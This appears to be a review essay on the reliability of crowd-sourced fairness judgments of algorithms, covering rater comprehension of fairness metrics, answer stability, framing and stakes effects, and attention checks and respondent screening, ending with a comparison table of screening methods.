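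The false-negative version of equal opportunity scored 0.11 lower than demographic parity. The researchers suggest that this version is a strange way to think about hiring, and several raters wrote that they didn't understand why qualified candidates weren't getting jobs. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. A guesser would score 0.38 on the questions kept for this version and 0.43 on those kept for demographic parity, which could account for up to half of the gap. One of the four remaining questions also had an error in an option that would otherwise have been correct. The option described a case with more qualified women than men but then explained this as "more women had low net sales", although high sales were what made someone qualified.

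The false-negative version is ordinary equal opportunity stated in the negative, since if 75% of qualified applicants get an offer, 25% don't. Nobody in the study saw it stated positively, so the result is decent evidence that this wording is hard to understand but weaker evidence that the idea is.

Raters were poor judges of their own understanding. In both studies, the median rater agreed that she was confident she could apply the rule. Confidence correlated with test score at 0.39 in Study 1 but had no detectable relationship with it in Study 2. Later studies with other tests found correlations of 0.26 and 0.33, so asking people whether they understood cannot replace testing them.

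Many raters also didn't stick to the rule, although the survey told them to use only that. In Study 1, 57 of 146 admitted relying at least partly on their own ideas, and in Study 2, 174 of 348 did. Saha and colleagues conclude that these people departed from the rule because they didn't understand it. They explained it less well than the others and disliked it less, whereas one would expect people who deliberately rejected the rule to dislike it more. Some raters may depart from a rule they do understand, though. In *I think this is fair* (2025), lay participants looked for finer-grained fairness than group statistics can show, and wanted metrics of their own. A rater like that could understand demographic parity and still consider it irrelevant.

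### Approval from people who misread the rule

People who understood the rule less also objected to it less, which is the most important finding for fairness surveys. In Study 1, raters who disagreed with demographic parity had a mean comprehension score of 7.02, compared with 5.50 for those who agreed with it. In Study 2, the score correlated at only −0.11 with liking the rule and with agreeing with it, which accounts for about 1% of the variation in each. Noise in a test weakens the measured correlation, but even if the score was as unreliable as its alpha of 0.38 suggests, correcting for this would strengthen the correlation only to about −0.18.

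Still, a researcher can't treat approval as endorsement without knowing who understood the question. Suppose 100 people rate a rule and half of them misread it. If 35 of the people who misread it and 20 of the people who understood it approve, the rule has 55% support, even though most of those who understood it rejected it. The small correlation in Study 2 suggests that such reversals are uncommon. They are most likely when opinion is almost evenly divided and when the rule is complicated.

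Saha and colleagues suggest that understanding goes with disapproval because people who grasp a fairness criterion also see its uncomfortable trade-offs. Demographic parity, for example, can require offers to unqualified applicants, and it sounds better to people who haven't noticed this.

Other explanations fit the same data. Raters may have got the objection from the test, which asked whether unqualified men must sometimes get offers and which they took before giving their opinion of the rule. Careless raters may have produced some of the correlation in Study 2 by guessing on the test and then clicking "agree". This explanation is weaker for Study 1, where people typed their opinions. Typed opinions have a different problem, though, because someone who can explain a rule clearly can probably also explain what is wrong with it, while a confused person may just write that it seems fair.

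The best evidence that understanding itself can reduce approval comes from Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* They showed 818 Prolific participants charts explaining a model's loan decisions, which favoured men. Participants who better understood the decisions tended to trust the model less (a correlation of −0.28), and a statistical analysis suggested that this was almost entirely because they saw more bias.

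The researchers then compared pairs of surveys that differed in one respect. The effects below are in standard deviations.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit numbers to a vague chart | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Redesigning the chart to make bias less obvious | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

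The first row supports the idea that raters notice more problems when they understand what they are judging. Because the researchers changed the chart, differences in education or carefulness are a much less likely explanation for the result than in Saha and colleagues' studies. The last row is more worrying because trust rose even though the model was just as biased as before. Whoever designs the display therefore has some control over the approval rating.

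Confusion may not always inflate approval. The model was biased, so people who understood it had a reason to distrust it. A reasonable rule that sounds bad could instead lose approval when people misunderstand it. The raters who wondered why qualified candidates weren't getting jobs may have marked down the false-negative rule for something it doesn't require.

### Judging outcomes without the formula

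A good defence of lay raters is that people can recognise unfair treatment without being able to define it, much as they can spot an ungrammatical sentence without having studied grammar. A researcher who wants opinions about outcomes can show raters the outcomes without the formulas.

*Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (2025) had Mechanical Turk workers play pirates who divide treasure. The researchers didn't ask whether a share was "fair" because they considered the question ill-defined, since people could understand the word differently. Instead, they asked some workers whether their share was acceptable and others whether they would swap it for another pirate's. A worker who wouldn't swap with anyone is free of envy, a formal fairness criterion that she doesn't need to know about to answer the question.

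Srivastava and colleagues similarly inferred a fairness criterion from raters' choices between two algorithms. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, object that such methods save people effort but hide the metric, so a person's choice can be matched to a criterion they don't hold. That may have happened to some of the raters whom Srivastava and colleagues matched to demographic parity.

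Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer more direct evidence for the defence in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They built FairAware, a dashboard showing four fairness metrics for an algorithm that suggests vacancies to job seekers. Seventy people from Prolific used it, half of them human-resources employees and half job seekers. Each chose an attribute, such as gender, and named the group that fared worst.

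Forty-two of the 70 named the right group. Of the rest, only four named a wrong group, while many gave an answer like "gender" instead of "female". Scores on a test of understanding didn't predict who succeeded, but time spent on the task did. The human-resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

So people can find a disadvantaged group without understanding the metrics. But the dashboard had already scored every group, and finding the lowest score is closer to reading a ranking than to judging fairness. Verheyden and colleagues make the same point, and warn that people may do worse when they have to trade one metric off against another. The defence is strongest when raters can see everything they are judging, and much weaker when they are asked in a survey whether a company should adopt a rule, because they then have to work out what the rule would do in cases they haven't seen.

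### Do explanations help?

One remedy is to ask raters about individual people instead of group statistics. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) does this because even college-educated people often can't work out percentages in their heads. This makes the task easier, but it also changes what raters judge. A rater who sees two similar applicants can say whether the company treated them alike, but she can't tell whether it rejected qualified women more often than qualified men.

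Clearer graphics also help, at least with understanding single decisions. In the loan study, people understood bar charts and printed numbers far better than displays that left them to infer how much each factor mattered. It is less clear whether pictures help people understand a fairness criterion. Saha and colleagues added pictures to every version of Study 2, and participants still scored close to chance. Because every version had pictures, the study cannot show whether they raised scores.

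The results for interactive tools are modest. The median score on the FairAware test rose from 39.6% to 43.2% after people used the dashboard for about 17 minutes. Everyone took the same test twice and there was no comparison group, so practice could account for some of that gain. People had also completed a tutorial before the first test, so the first score already reflects some teaching. Most of the marks were for questions about the dashboard's own overall fairness score, and only 16% were for questions explicitly about what the metrics mean.

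The paper itself contains an example of how easy these metrics are to misread. It warns that some people may wrongly think a high "impact ratio" means an algorithm is fair. But by the paper's own definition, the ratio compares a group's rate of suggestions with that of the most privileged group, and values below 0.8 signal a problem, so a high ratio is favorable.

An explanation can also change what people do. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, 48 non-experts made parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. People testing an early version understood the direction and size of the bias but not its effect on decisions, so the researchers added a short video. Participants made less biased decisions with the recommendations and charts than they did alone. But the recommendations were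 designed to be balanced between groups, and adding the charts made decisions only marginally fairer, so most of the reduction in bias may have come from the recommendations.

Teaching people before asking them looks more promising, although the samples are tiny. In the *EARN Fairness* study, 18 people with no AI background spent an hour with a tool that explained eight metrics for a credit-rating model. None of them ranked demographic parity first, although it had matched the judgments of most of Srivastava and colleagues' raters. Seven preferred conditional statistical parity, which compares groups only among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as credit history. That option wasn't available to the earlier raters, and some of them might have preferred it too.

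Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, had 18 lay people build their own fairness criteria. Participants first described fairness in plain words, so that experts' definitions wouldn't replace their own. They then studied explanation cards for eight metrics and turned their ideas into measurable conditions, with help from software and a researcher.

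They produced 47 criteria. Fifteen used one of the metrics from the cards, and 18 dealt with which information the model may use and how much it may count. One person wanted qualified people in unskilled jobs to have the same chance of a good credit rating as qualified people in other jobs, which is equal opportunity applied to a group that the law doesn't usually protect. Three people came up with the false negative rate, which wasn't on any card. The equal opportunity card gave them some help, because it expresses the same idea positively. Still, they were using an idea that many of Saha and colleagues' raters had failed to understand.

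The sessions averaged about 95 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for Saha and colleagues' second survey, and a researcher was present throughout. Few crowd studies could afford that for several hundred people. Verheyden and colleagues recommend a cheaper option, which is to build short comprehension checks into the task and explain again whatever a person gets wrong. They also suggest giving more weight to the opinions of people who understand the material. This is less drastic than removing those who fail a check, but it raises a similar problem. If education affects comprehension as much as it did in Saha and colleagues' second study, that weighting would give graduates more say about what is fair.

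## Whether a rater would answer differently next time

A rater who understands a rule may still give it a 5 on Monday and a 3 on Thursday. Something may have changed in between, such as the wording of the question or her own chance of benefiting from the rule, or nothing may have changed. Researchers usually test whether circumstances matter by assigning people at random to different versions of a survey and comparing the averages. To measure response stability, which is how often a rater gives the same answer to the same question, they have to ask the same people again.

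A rater who learns that a hiring algorithm makes twice as many errors about women as about men has a good reason to lower her fairness rating, so a changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. It is harder to say what her reason could be if she lowers it because she sees the same error rates in a chart instead of a sentence.

### The same data as text or as a chart

*Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors* (Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues, 2021) tested how the format of information affected the fairness judgments of 80 US workers from Prolific. The study used real records of criminal defendants in Florida and of borrowers from a lending company. Workers decided whether an algorithm that predicts new crimes or unpaid loans should use each piece of information, such as a person's age, number of earlier convictions or loan amount. They also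 scored how fair it would be to use each one, from 0 to 100.

Half the workers saw the data as a scatterplot and half as a written summary. Within each half, some also saw who actually went on to reoffend or failed to repay. The researchers dropped five people who got both questions about the background material wrong, leaving 75.

The effect of showing workers a written summary instead of a scatterplot depended on which information the algorithm would use. If a worker who saw a scatterplot had a 50% chance of wanting the loan algorithm to use the loan amount, a written summary would have raised that chance to about 68%, by the researchers' estimates. For the borrower's age, it would have lowered the chance from 50% to about 31%. In the crime scenario, the estimated effect for age was close to zero, so the reversal may be specific to loans. All these estimates are rough because each version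 of the survey had only about 20 people.

Both formats came from the same records, but the text condensed the data into three categories, while the scatterplot showed the individual points, so workers could see their spread. Some of the difference may therefore be a reasonable reaction to the extra detail, but some is probably misreading, since one worker who saw a scatterplot wrote, "I wasn't sure if I was reading the graphs entirely correctly."

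Showing workers what had happened to people made them less willing to include information in the crime scenario but made little difference for loans. This effect is easier to defend, because whether older defendants reoffend less often is directly relevant to whether a court should consider age.

Van Berkel and colleagues conclude that scatterplots lowered perceived fairness, but they report the effect of format only on the yes-or-no decisions and not on the 0-to-100 scores. Fairness scores averaged 77 for information that workers wanted to include and 25 for information they wanted to leave out, so the conclusion is plausible, though the researchers didn't test it directly.

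### Wording, resources and politics

*Who Gets What, According to Whom?* (Hannan, Chen and Joseph, 2021) found that wording, a major concern among survey researchers, mattered less than one might expect. In the study, 747 US workers on Mechanical Turk each made ten choices between two fictional people who needed the same thing. Depending on the version, this was tuition aid, housing, relief from Covid pain or a life-saving Covid device. The researchers randomized each fictional person's age, race, criminal record, upbringing and four other attributes to estimate how much each attribute affected the chance of being chosen.

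The wording of the question varied in two ways. Some workers were asked which choice was "most fair", and others whom they would choose. Some gave the resource to one person, and others took it away from one. Across four resources, this made eight comparisons. Wording had a detectable effect in three, all involving tuition aid or pain relief, where less was at stake.

Some of these three effects may be false alarms, since anyone who runs eight tests at the usual 5% threshold has about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one. A stricter threshold that allows for this leaves only one effect, the difference between giving and taking away tuition aid. But each resource had fewer than 190 workers, and the researchers acknowledge that their sample may have been too small, or their change of wording too slight, to reveal a difference.

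The word "fair" changed people's choices very little, which is reassuring but also raises a doubt about what fairness questions measure. If people choose the same person whether or not the question mentions fairness, they may be answering a general question about who should get the resource.

The resource mattered much more. Workers were more likely than chance to choose 70-year-olds for housing and pain relief, and less likely to choose them for tuition aid or a life-saving device. These choices are compatible with each other, though Hannan and colleagues found the pattern hard to predict. Somebody who wants to help whoever will benefit most could reason that an older person has fewer years left to benefit from a degree or a life-saving device, while pain is just as bad at 70.

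Answers also varied with the workers' politics. Democrats allocated almost 10% more to fellow Democrats, and Republicans about 5% more to fellow Republicans. It is hard to see how party membership could make anyone more deserving of a ventilator. Democrats were also more likely to choose people who had grown up poor than people who had grown up rich, while Republicans showed no significant difference. This second difference looks like ordinary moral disagreement. No individual changed her answer in either case, but repeating the study with more Republicans could produce a different average.

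Workers' ratings also differed somewhat from their choices. After choosing, workers rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. They were mostly accurate, but they overstated how much they had relied on health, especially for the life-saving device. A researcher who had only the ratings would therefore have overestimated the effect of health on their choices.

### When the algorithm has judged the rater

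For *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Ruotong Wang, Maxwell Harper and Haiyi Zhu told 590 Mechanical Turk workers in early 2019 that the platform was trying out an algorithm for awarding its Master qualification. They made these raters believe that the algorithm had already judged them.

Workers read how the company had developed the algorithm and saw its error rates for different groups. Half saw nearly equal rates of around 6%, and the other half saw unequal rates, including 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Everyone had to answer quiz questions about the description correctly before going on. They then said whether they expected to pass, entered their worker ID and learned whether the algorithm had passed or failed them. In fact there was no algorithm and the result was random, as the researchers explained at the end.

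The fairness score was the average of six answers on a seven-point scale. Failing lowered the score by 1.04 points and seeing unequal error rates lowered it by 0.41, among the 579 workers who remained after an attention check.

A worker's own result is also evidence about the algorithm, so self-interest may not be the only reason it affects her rating. If she fails despite years of good work, the algorithm probably made a mistake. One of the six statements she had to rate was that the process "will make mistakes", so she has some reason to lower her fairness rating.

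This explanation works less well for the 153 workers who had expected to fail. Failure should not have surprised them, yet those who failed still gave lower ratings than those who passed. But a worker can expect to fail without deserving to. One woman over 54, for example, expected to fail because the description suggested that the algorithm was worse at judging people like her.

Still, one result is very little evidence of how an algorithm treats thousands of other people. It lowered ratings two and a half times as much as a table of error rates for every group did, which seems hard to justify as a reaction to evidence alone. The ratio depends on the error rates the researchers chose, and a wider gap between groups might have lowered ratings more than failing did. Workers without a bachelor's degree reacted most strongly to the result, while those with more than a bachelor's degree, of whom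 there were only 70, hardly changed their ratings.

### Choosing an algorithm and being subject to it

Companies usually choose hiring algorithms, and applicants have to live with them. Estornell, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Features Used by Algorithms on Perceptions of Fairness*, recreated this division on Mechanical Turk with 114 "selectors" and 1,404 "workers". The job was to label pictures of dogs by breed, and there were three algorithms for deciding who got it:

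- Algorithm 1 used only a worker's score on a dog-labelling test.
- Algorithm 2 also used the worker's eyesight and age.
- Algorithm 3 added the occupation and income of the worker's parents. According to the researchers' invented figures, it was the most accurate.

Each selector saw two of these, recommended one and said which was fairer. Workers took the test and were then told whether the algorithm had hired them, but the decision was random, as in the Master experiment. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the procedure was fair, whether the decision was justified and how satisfied they were.

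Selectors mostly favoured accuracy. They judged Algorithm 3 the fairest, even though it used parental income to decide who could recognise a beagle. Workers who got the job gave higher ratings than those who didn't, and rated the three algorithms about equally. Workers who didn't get the job and knew the accuracy figures reacted better to Algorithms 2 and 3 than to Algorithm 1. That difference was statistically significant for satisfaction and for whether the decision was justified, but not for fairness.

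So people may judge fairness differently depending on which side of the decision they are on. The experiment can't establish this firmly, because the two groups also had different tasks. Selectors compared two algorithms just after recommending one of them, and may have felt a little awkward calling the other fairer. Workers rated a single procedure that had just been used to judge them.

Workers who reported poor eyesight, and whose algorithm used eyesight, gave ratings about one point lower than other workers, a larger effect than that of getting the job. Their complaint was more specific than disappointment, since the algorithm was considering something they couldn't help. However, among only the workers who didn't get the job, the difference in the fairness rating was no longer statistically significant.

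Estornell and colleagues also wanted a measure that could cost workers money, so they gave each worker a dollar and asked if they wanted to share any of it with the selector who had supposedly recommended the algorithm. Workers who didn't get the job gave lower ratings than those who did, but were about as likely to share. When workers didn't know the accuracy figures, those who didn't get the job were less likely to share after being judged by Algorithm 3 than by the other two, although their ratings of the three algorithms barely differed.

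The sharing decisions suggest that people disliked Algorithm 3 in a way the ratings didn't capture. But a worker may keep the dollar out of annoyance at the selector, which isn't quite the same as judging a procedure unfair.

### Hypothetical and real stakes

The stakes in the dog-labelling experiment were real but small, since a worker who missed out lost 50 cents. Estornell and colleagues note that higher stakes might change people's views of fairness, but that large payments would raise an ethical problem because they could pressure people into taking part.

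To isolate the effect of stakes, a researcher would have to ask people the same fairness question with and without money depending on the answer. Peng and colleagues proposed such an experiment in 2020. A thousand Mechanical Turk workers would spend up to an hour transcribing handwriting for a fixed payment. They would then vote between pairs of schemes for dividing a bonus according to how much and how well each person had transcribed.

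Half of the workers would vote hypothetically. The other half would know that the researchers were going to carry out one of their votes, picked at random. Since any vote might be carried out, a worker would have no reason to vote for a scheme she didn't want. Half of each group would also see each scheme's smallest, largest and average bonus. Peng and colleagues planned to work out how hypothetical votes predict real ones, so that a survey could forecast what people will want before anyone deploys a system.

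The paper sets out this design but reports no results. Even with results, it would not be obvious which votes to believe. Suppose a fast typist says in the hypothetical version that equal bonuses are fairest, then votes for payment by the line when the money is real. She may have voted for what she wanted the second time without changing her mind about what was fair, though an economist might call that vote her true preference. We don't let judges hear cases in which they have a financial interest, and the same reasoning favours the hypothetical vote. But generosity costs nothing in the hypothetical version, so people can give whichever answer sounds best.

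The choice depends on what the rating is for. A company that wants to know whether staff will tolerate a pay scheme should look at real votes, while one that wants an impartial opinion about fairness may learn more from people with nothing to gain.

### The same question ten times

The experiments on circumstances mostly compared different people, so they can't show how often one person changes her answer. Peng and colleagues mention economic research by Andreoni and others suggesting that people may not have a stable preference between equal chances and equal outcomes. More detailed evidence on repeated answers comes from research on kidney transplants.

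*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies, which recruited 30 and 82 Prolific workers. Each worker took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In each session, they saw 60 pairs of fictional patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. Six of the pairs were repeated in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. The researchers shuffled the order of each patient's details and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise.

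The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work.

Many people dropped out, so the researchers analysed the 19 and 52 who had answered at least half of the questions. A person's response stability for a pair was the share of times she chose whichever patient she chose more often, so it can't fall below 50%. Someone who answered ten times by flipping a coin would score about 62% on average, because one side usually comes up more than five times.

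| Repeated pair in the second study | Share of all answers for the more popular patient | Average response stability |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pair 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Easy pair 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Easy pair 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial pair 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial pair 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial pair 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

People hardly ever changed their answers to the easy pairs. According to the paper's summary, they changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10–18% of the time, but the detailed results are at the lower end of that range. People departed from their usual answer about 10% of the time on the one pair in the first study that clearly divided them, and 12–14% of the time in the second study. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

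Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of the changed answers. For the most evenly divided pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. In the second study, people also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks were probably rare.

A better explanation is that some choices were close. The researchers used each person's answers to estimate how much weight she gave each detail, then used those weights to score both patients. Answers were less stable when the two scores were closer together, with a correlation of 0.43 between the gap and stability for the controversial pairs. Someone who considers two patients equally deserving can pick a different one each time without changing her mind.

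Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each session and checked how often the models agreed over all possible pairs of patients. In the second study, models of the same person agreed 79.6% of the time, compared with 73.4% for models of different people. About half of the apparent inconsistency within a person came from the method, because even models trained on answers from an imaginary person who always followed one rule agreed only 88.6% of the time.

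### A change of mind or noise

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of the kidney experiment. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed all the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, these participants changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, and more often when each patient had several points in their favour. They were probably more careful than most survey respondents, so a typical sample might change their answers more often.

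Keswani and colleagues distinguish a legitimate change of moral view from noise caused by things like tiredness, but they found it hard to tell the two apart. Some participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. They may have been getting bored, which would make their early answers the better guide, or they may have worked out what they really cared about, which would favor the later ones. Another group kept changing how much weight they gave to different details. This looks more like noise, although they may have been treating each case on its own merits. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot settle this from choices alone and should also ask people for their reasons.

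Both experiments tested moral choices rather than fairness ratings. Participants chose between two patients, while someone rating a hiring algorithm typically has to interpret the word "fair", which has several meanings, and choose a point on a seven-point scale. No one seems to have published equivalent repeat tests of fairness ratings. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) describes a similar gap in labelling data for AI systems, where teams routinely check whether different people agree but rarely check whether one person would give the same label later. It suggests the second check may be more useful for subjective tasks. *(De)Noise* (2024), which deals with inconsistency between decision-makers, likewise leaves the consistency of one person over time to future work.

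Evidence from other tasks varies a lot. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same texts twice for signs of social influence. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Experts averaged 0.51 and non-experts 0.39. Both groups had labelled many other texts in between, so some of the changes may have been improvements. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of the similarity of two texts were highly stable when they rated them again after a long delay, with the texts in reverse order.

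Fairness is presumably more like social influence than like similarity, but this is a guess. Lima and colleagues paid each rater £1.20, so paying 100 of them to repeat their ratings a week later to find out would have cost £120 plus Prolific's fees.

### Unsteady raters and steady averages

Suppose a rater gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 86% of the time, which is about the average for the controversial kidney pairs. If a researcher asks her twice, the probability that she gives her usual answer first and the other one second is 0.86 × 0.14, or about 12%. The reverse order is equally likely, so the probability that she contradicts herself is about 24%.

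This calculation assumes that she has only two possible answers, that she is equally likely to give her usual answer each time, and that her first answer doesn't affect her second. If she remembers what she said, she will probably contradict herself less. If she changes her mind for good, her answers may agree an hour apart but not a month apart. A seven-point scale needs a different calculation, because moving from 5 to 4 is a much smaller change than moving from "yes" to "no".

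The 24% is also correct only if everyone is equally stable, but in the kidney study some people never changed their answers and others answered almost at random. If stability has mean *m* and standard deviation *s* across people, the average probability of a contradiction is 2(*m* − *m*² − *s*²). With a mean of 0.86 and the standard deviation of about 0.14 that Boerstler and colleagues found, this is roughly 20%. So on a hard question, researchers who exclude people for contradicting themselves would lose many careful people.

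A group average can be much steadier than the individual answers behind it. In a hypothetical vote on whether a rule is fair, 600 of 1,000 raters usually say yes and 400 usually say no, and each gives their usual answer 86% of the time. The expected number of yes votes is 600 × 0.86 + 400 × 0.14 = 572. If they all vote again a week later, about 240 of them will change their answer, but roughly 120 will switch in each direction, so the expected total is still 572. The actual total will typically differ from that by about 11 votes, or one percentage point. With 50 raters, the typical difference would be about five percentage points.

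A steady average can still be slightly wrong. In this example, 60% of raters usually consider the rule fair, but the survey result stays at about 57% because random answers pull it towards an even split. Recruiting more raters of the same kind doesn't remove this error, but asking each rater several times and counting her most common answer would reduce it.

Boerstler and colleagues are more pessimistic about averages. In their most evenly divided pair, 52.9% of answers favoured patient A, and they argue that because individuals' answers are unstable, it is hard to be certain that the group really favours A. But these 52 people answered up to 20 times each, so most of their random changes should have cancelled out in the group's average. The number of people is a bigger reason for doubt, because another sample of 52 could easily have differed by five percentage points, enough to put patient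 B ahead.

Averaging doesn't help a researcher who wants to know what one particular person thinks. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, matched each rater to a fairness criterion using 20 answers from a single sitting. When Keswani and colleagues trained models to predict individual participants' kidney choices, the error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

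Random changes also cancel out only if people's answers change independently. A confusing chart or a failed qualification test pushes many people's answers in the same direction. If an algorithm has just rejected everyone in the sample, recruiting another thousand people it rejected will give a more precise estimate of the same lowered rating.

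## Attention checks and exclusion rules

A careful rater may change her answer because the choice is close, but averaging many ratings removes much of that variation. Averaging doesn't remove the influence of raters who never read the question, because their answers have nothing to do with what the group thinks. Some of these raters are tired or distracted. Others are bogus respondents, who answer without regard to the truth to collect the reward.

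Suppose only 2% of people consider a certain hiring algorithm fair. A researcher surveys 1,000 people, and 180 of them answer yes or no at random. About 90 of those 180 say yes, as do about 16 of the other 820, so 10.6% of the sample appears to consider the algorithm fair, about five times the true figure. Most of these apparent supporters have no opinion about the algorithm. If all 180 had clicked "yes", apparent support would be 19.6%.

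Random answers distort the result far less when opinion is divided. If 40% of people really considered the algorithm fair, the same 180 random answers would raise the result only to 41.8%. Random answers also can't reverse a comparison between two algorithms if they are equally common in both sets of ratings. With true support of 60% for one algorithm and 40% for the other, the survey would show 58.2% and 41.8%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to about 16. Bogus respondents are therefore most worrying when researchers report that a small minority holds some surprising view.

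### Checks inside the survey

The simplest attention check is an item with an instructed answer, such as "Please select 'Disagree'" in a list of opinions. On a five-point scale, someone clicking at random has a one in five chance of passing one such item and a one in 25 chance of passing two. But experienced crowd workers recognize these items and can skim for them while ignoring everything else. An AI system can also follow the instruction.

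Researchers can make the instruction harder to spot. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people which of eleven news sources they used, but the question text told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Someone ticking boxes at random would almost never pick that combination. But a person who skims the question and truthfully ticks her usual news sources also fails.

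A trap question asks about something almost certainly untrue of anyone. For its test of screening methods, Pew Research Center used four:

- whether respondents used Fizzypress, an invented social media platform (6% said they did)
- whether they had received payments in 2023 from the United States Railroad Administration, which closed in 1920 (9%)
- whether they had visited the International Space Station (10%)
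- whether they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, of which there have only ever been two (8%)

These questions work because bogus respondents often say yes, hoping to qualify for a survey, but someone who clicks "no" throughout passes all four.

One trap question is not enough. Of all respondents, 18% said yes to at least one of the four, but only 10% said yes to the space station question, which caught the most people. A survey with that question alone would have missed over 40% of the people the four questions flagged together. However, adding traps also flags more careful people by mistake. If careful people click the wrong button 1% of the time, four traps will wrongly flag almost 4% of them. Researchers could require two wrong answers before removing anyone, but that would let more bogus respondents through.

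Repeated questions are better at catching random clicking, since a person who picks answers at random will usually contradict herself. They don't catch someone who gives the same answer to everything. They also penalise careful raters for being unsure, because a rater who gives her usual answer to hard yes-or-no questions 86% of the time will contradict herself on about 24% of them when they are repeated.

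### Checks on the finished answers

Other checks need no extra questions. Researchers can remove people who finished implausibly fast, but a bogus respondent can avoid this by leaving the survey open in another tab. They can also look for straightlining, which means giving identical answers throughout, but this check misses anyone who varies their answers. According to Pew Research Center, neither check detects most bogus respondents.

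Attention checks and exclusion rules can also remove honest people. In a survey about which information a court may use to decide bail, a rater who objects to the whole idea could sincerely give every item the lowest score. Identical answers are more suspicious when a survey includes contradictory statements, since nobody can sensibly agree strongly with both "the algorithm is fair" and "the algorithm is unfair".

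Written answers give a researcher more evidence of whether a respondent is genuine. Pew Research Center asked people what they would like politicians to know about their own situation. Most answered the question, but some typed gibberish, praised a product or wrote things like "Pizza". The researchers classed 12% of answers as problematic. They didn't count the 19% who skipped the question or had nothing to say, because the survey had told people they could skip anything. A bogus respondent could therefore pass by writing nothing. Someone can also paste in a fluent answer from a chatbot. The researchers labelled 1% of answers as probable AI, but noted that these had a distinctive style and that they may have missed subtler ones.

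Reading more than 11,000 answers is slow, so the researchers had GPT-4o sort them. Its labels matched human labels on 89% of 1,200 test answers. That is good enough to estimate the quality of a sample, but a researcher using the labels to reject individual workers would need to check the flagged answers by hand.

### Filters before the survey, and pay

Crowd platforms let researchers screen workers by approval rate, which reflects a worker's whole history, as no single check can. But the rate depends on how carefully other researchers reviewed earlier submissions, so a worker can have a perfect record if nobody noticed their careless answers.

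A strict filter can also exclude careful newcomers. In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) required at least 50 previous submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of 99% or more. One mistaken rejection would have excluded a worker with 50 submissions by lowering her rate to 98%, while a worker with 1,000 submissions could have had ten rejections and still qualified.

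Prescreening services test people just before the survey. CloudResearch's system, Sentry, presents a few questions designed to detect inattention and a habit of saying yes, and requires a short written answer. It also checks the person's device, browser and location for technical signs of deception. People who fail normally never reach the survey, so the researcher does not pay for their answers but cannot easily find out what they would have said.

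Higher pay is supposed to encourage workers to answer carefully. Participants in the parole study in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* earned £11.54 an hour, and all 48 passed the attention checks. But the study had no lower-paid group, so the pass rate may have had other causes. Higher pay also makes a survey more attractive to people who intend to click through it without reading.

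A bonus can be tied more closely to effort. Of the 88 studies in Kaur and colleagues' review that described their pay, 47 offered a base amount plus a bonus. In one, participants earned $1 for taking part and up to another $1 for accurate forecasts. That works for forecasts because they turn out right or wrong, but nobody can mark a fairness rating as correct. Paying raters who agree with the majority would be worse than paying no bonus, because it would reward them for guessing what other people think. A researcher can more safely pay a bonus for correct answers to questions about the material, such as how many offers each group received.

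### A test of three screening methods

Pew Research Center published the most useful recent test of these methods in August 2026. It surveyed an opt-in sample of 11,114 US adults in November 2024, just after the presidential election. The researchers compared the four trap questions, Sentry, and voter-file matching, which involves asking people for their name and address and looking them up in a national database of registered voters. They let people take the survey even if they failed a check, so they could calculate how each method would have changed the answers.

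Trap questions flagged 1,963 people (18%), and Sentry flagged 5,369 (48%). Voter-file matching would have removed 7,137 (64%), mostly because 51% of the sample declined to give their contact details. The researchers could match 73% of those who did give them.

Nobody knows which of the 11,114 people were bogus, so the researchers looked for signs of carelessness in the answers of those who remained. They counted people who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, many of them about uncommon characteristics. They also measured how much more often people chose an answer when it was listed first, which should make no difference to someone who reads the whole list.

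| | No screening | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said yes to at least 10 of 15 questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Gave a problematic written answer | 12% | 7% | 5% | about 12% |
| Average gain from being listed first, in points | 7 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Harris's lead over Trump, in points | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

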